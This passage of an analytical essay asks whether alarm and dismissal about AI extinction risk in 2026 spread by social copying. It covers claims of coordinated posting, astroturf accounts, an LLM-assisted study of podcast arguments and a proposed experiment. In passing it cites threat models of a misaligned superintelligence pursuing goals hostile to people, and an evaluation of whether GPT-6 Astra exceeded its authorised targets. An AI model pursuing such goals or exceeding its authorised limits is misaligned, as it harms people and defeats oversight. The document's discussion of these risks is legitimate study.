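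Sacks and Thayer have some evidence. The Wall Street Journal reportedly published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's posts, although *L'ADN* says nobody can check this now because the page has changed. Thayer found that the first three people to share the posts with comments all worked for groups concerned with AI policy. One was Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Muse adds that a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, recommended more than $2 million for that project in 2025 and $516,000 for Encode AI, where another of the three works.

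Coxon probably did tell the Journal in advance, but people with news to announce often do that, and it doesn't require a plot. Muse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post, and Coxon has said that he worked with nobody. The links between the early sharers matter because these people had held the same views for years, so their agreement that night told readers almost nothing new about AI.

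Some dismissal also has an organised source. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors the AI industry, linked two accounts to Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future. The first, an X account called "Doomers are dumb", made dismissal look more popular. The second, "John Doomer", posed as a violent opponent of AI and once posted a picture of an assault rifle, which made alarm look deranged. Nobody has shown that either account had much influence in September.

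Looking for shared mistakes would be a better way to trace copying. Two writers who check a fact separately may both get it right, but they are unlikely to make the same error. Researchers could list every article and post that gave the wrong length for Coxon's time at Anthropic and see which came first. They could do the same with mistakes in the alarmed coverage, such as any report that said existing models could wipe people out.

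### Evidence, private views and the price of speaking

Marcus's opinion of the extinction risk hardly changed between 2023 and September 2026, though AI improved enormously. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported that he had signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause but not the extinction statement that May. He may be stubborn, but he questions how a powerful machine would kill everyone, and higher test scores don't show how it could.

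Coxon calls events like the attack on Hugging Face "warning shots", so he has treated bad news as evidence about AI risk. Good news should count as evidence too, but nobody has checked whether worried people lowered their estimates of the risk after GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised targets in OpenAI's test. AI Impacts' surveys can't show whether they did, because they don't follow the same people each time.

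Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press and "express fear privately". If so, people inside AI companies are under pressure to sound calm. Hubinger and Marks support his account of how worried people are, but they said so openly, which suggests that the pressure is not very strong, at least at Anthropic. Nobody has compared executives' public statements with their answers to an anonymous survey.

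There are no such data on the other side either. A Republican congressman may be more worried than he admits, though Trump clearly hadn't silenced everyone. *Talking Points Memo* reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had voiced mild caution, and that Trump ally Steve Bannon was about to appear with Coxon and Senator Bernie Sanders to demand tighter controls.

Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Anthropic employees had to stay for six months before they owned any of their shares, and that Coxon left after four. Giving up the shares is some evidence that he meant what he said. But he would also have lost them by leaving quietly, which he says was his first plan, so speaking out didn't cost him the shares. It did bring attacks on his character, but it also gave him an audience of more than 100 million.

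Hubinger kept his job. An Anthropic employee who called extinction warnings nonsense might face worse consequences than Hubinger did for endorsing one, but nobody has measured this. Bender may be right that broadcasters neglect sceptics, but in the country as a whole, neither alarm nor dismissal was hard to express that month. Kaplan soon gave a second long interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), and the most prominent dismissal came from the president.

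### Where the two sides disagree

If people on one side were only repeating a slogan, we might expect them to have few reasons. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examined the reasons guests gave in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast is a series of long interviews, many with scientists and technologists.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately picked out each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source and produced a final version. The models also filled in premises that a guest had left unspoken. The premises fell into five types, including definitions. The analysis found 209 conclusions about extinction risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic.

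The researchers then had the models compare each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, even when the two guests had never met. They looked for "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any other. The examples in the table come from the optimist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
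|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI, as spam filters block spam | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements were about what AI will do or about cause and effect. The guests disagreed about current facts only half as often as their use of facts would suggest. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree on the present state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

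Marcus and Coxon differ in a similar way. They disagree about a forecast, how soon AI will become dangerous, and probably about a causal question, whether a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. Events can settle the forecast, but the causal question is harder to settle, and it helps explain why Kaplan and Coxon drew such different conclusions from the same attack on Hugging Face.

Koçak and colleagues also counted the causal stories the guests told and found more than thirty on each side. Only 12 speakers told the most common pessimistic story, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for people. This variety suggests that neither side is repeating a single argument, at least among people who go on this podcast. But podcast guests have hours to explain their views, and people who share a post or nod along at lunch may have no such explanation for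 theirs.

The method may also make people look more thoughtful than they are. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the models had supplied, assuming the speaker was coherent. A guest who repeats something he heard could therefore be credited with a tidy argument. Two people checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they were checking the models' reading of the words, not how the guest had formed his opinion. The researchers say that a person's stated reasoning may differ from his private reasoning.

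### Is "cascade" just a name for views one rejects?

Someone could object that people only call an opinion a cascade when they disagree with it, so their use of the word shows only which side they are on. *PJ Media* lists "waves of hysteria" that include climate change, fear of nuclear energy, COVID, data centres and AI, and its writer plainly rejects them all. People who worry about AI can do the same by calling all dismissal conformity.

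A deeper problem is that most true beliefs would fail some of the five tests. Nearly everyone who believes the Earth goes round the Sun heard it from a teacher, who had also heard it from someone. The repetition added no information, and the belief goes back to a few astronomers. It is still sound, because those astronomers had observed the sky and anyone with a telescope can check their findings. So copying undermines a belief only when the people at the start of the chain knew little, or when nobody further along checks.

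The word "cascade" is still useful if the person using it says beforehand what would count as one and applies the same standard to a view she holds. By that standard, September's record shows plenty of copying on both sides, but not what share of either side's opinions came from copying. Until someone measures that share, neither side has grounds to call the other merely a cascade.

### A study that could decide

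Researchers could measure it with an experiment on groups of colleagues or friends. They would choose some groups in which most members say AI risk is hype and others in which most say they are worried. Everyone would estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. A randomly chosen half would answer anonymously, and the other half would know that their group would see their answers.

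The main measure would be the share of people who put the chance at 10 per cent or more. If that share is about half, the researchers would need roughly 1,600 people for each way of answering within each kind of group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. With two kinds of group and two ways of answering, the study would need about 6,400 people in total, or somewhat more because members of a group tend to resemble one another.

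Next, the researchers would show some participants the estimates of strangers who admit to having read nothing about AI. Anyone judging independently should ignore these estimates, so any movement towards them would be copying. Other participants would read a plain account of either the Hugging Face attack or the test in which GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its targets. People who respond to evidence should become somewhat more worried after reading about the attack and somewhat less worried after reading about the test, whichever group they belong to.

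If dismissal spreads by conformity, people in the dismissive groups should give lower estimates when their friends can see their answers, and should follow uninformed strangers who aren't worried. These effects should be much smaller in the worried groups. If the alarm is manufactured, as Sacks and others think, the pattern should reverse, with people in the worried groups exaggerating their fear in front of their friends. If the differences are small everywhere, both accusations are wrong. People in the urn experiments gave their own evidence too much weight, so the most likely result is moderate copying in both kinds of group, mostly among people who have read little about AI.
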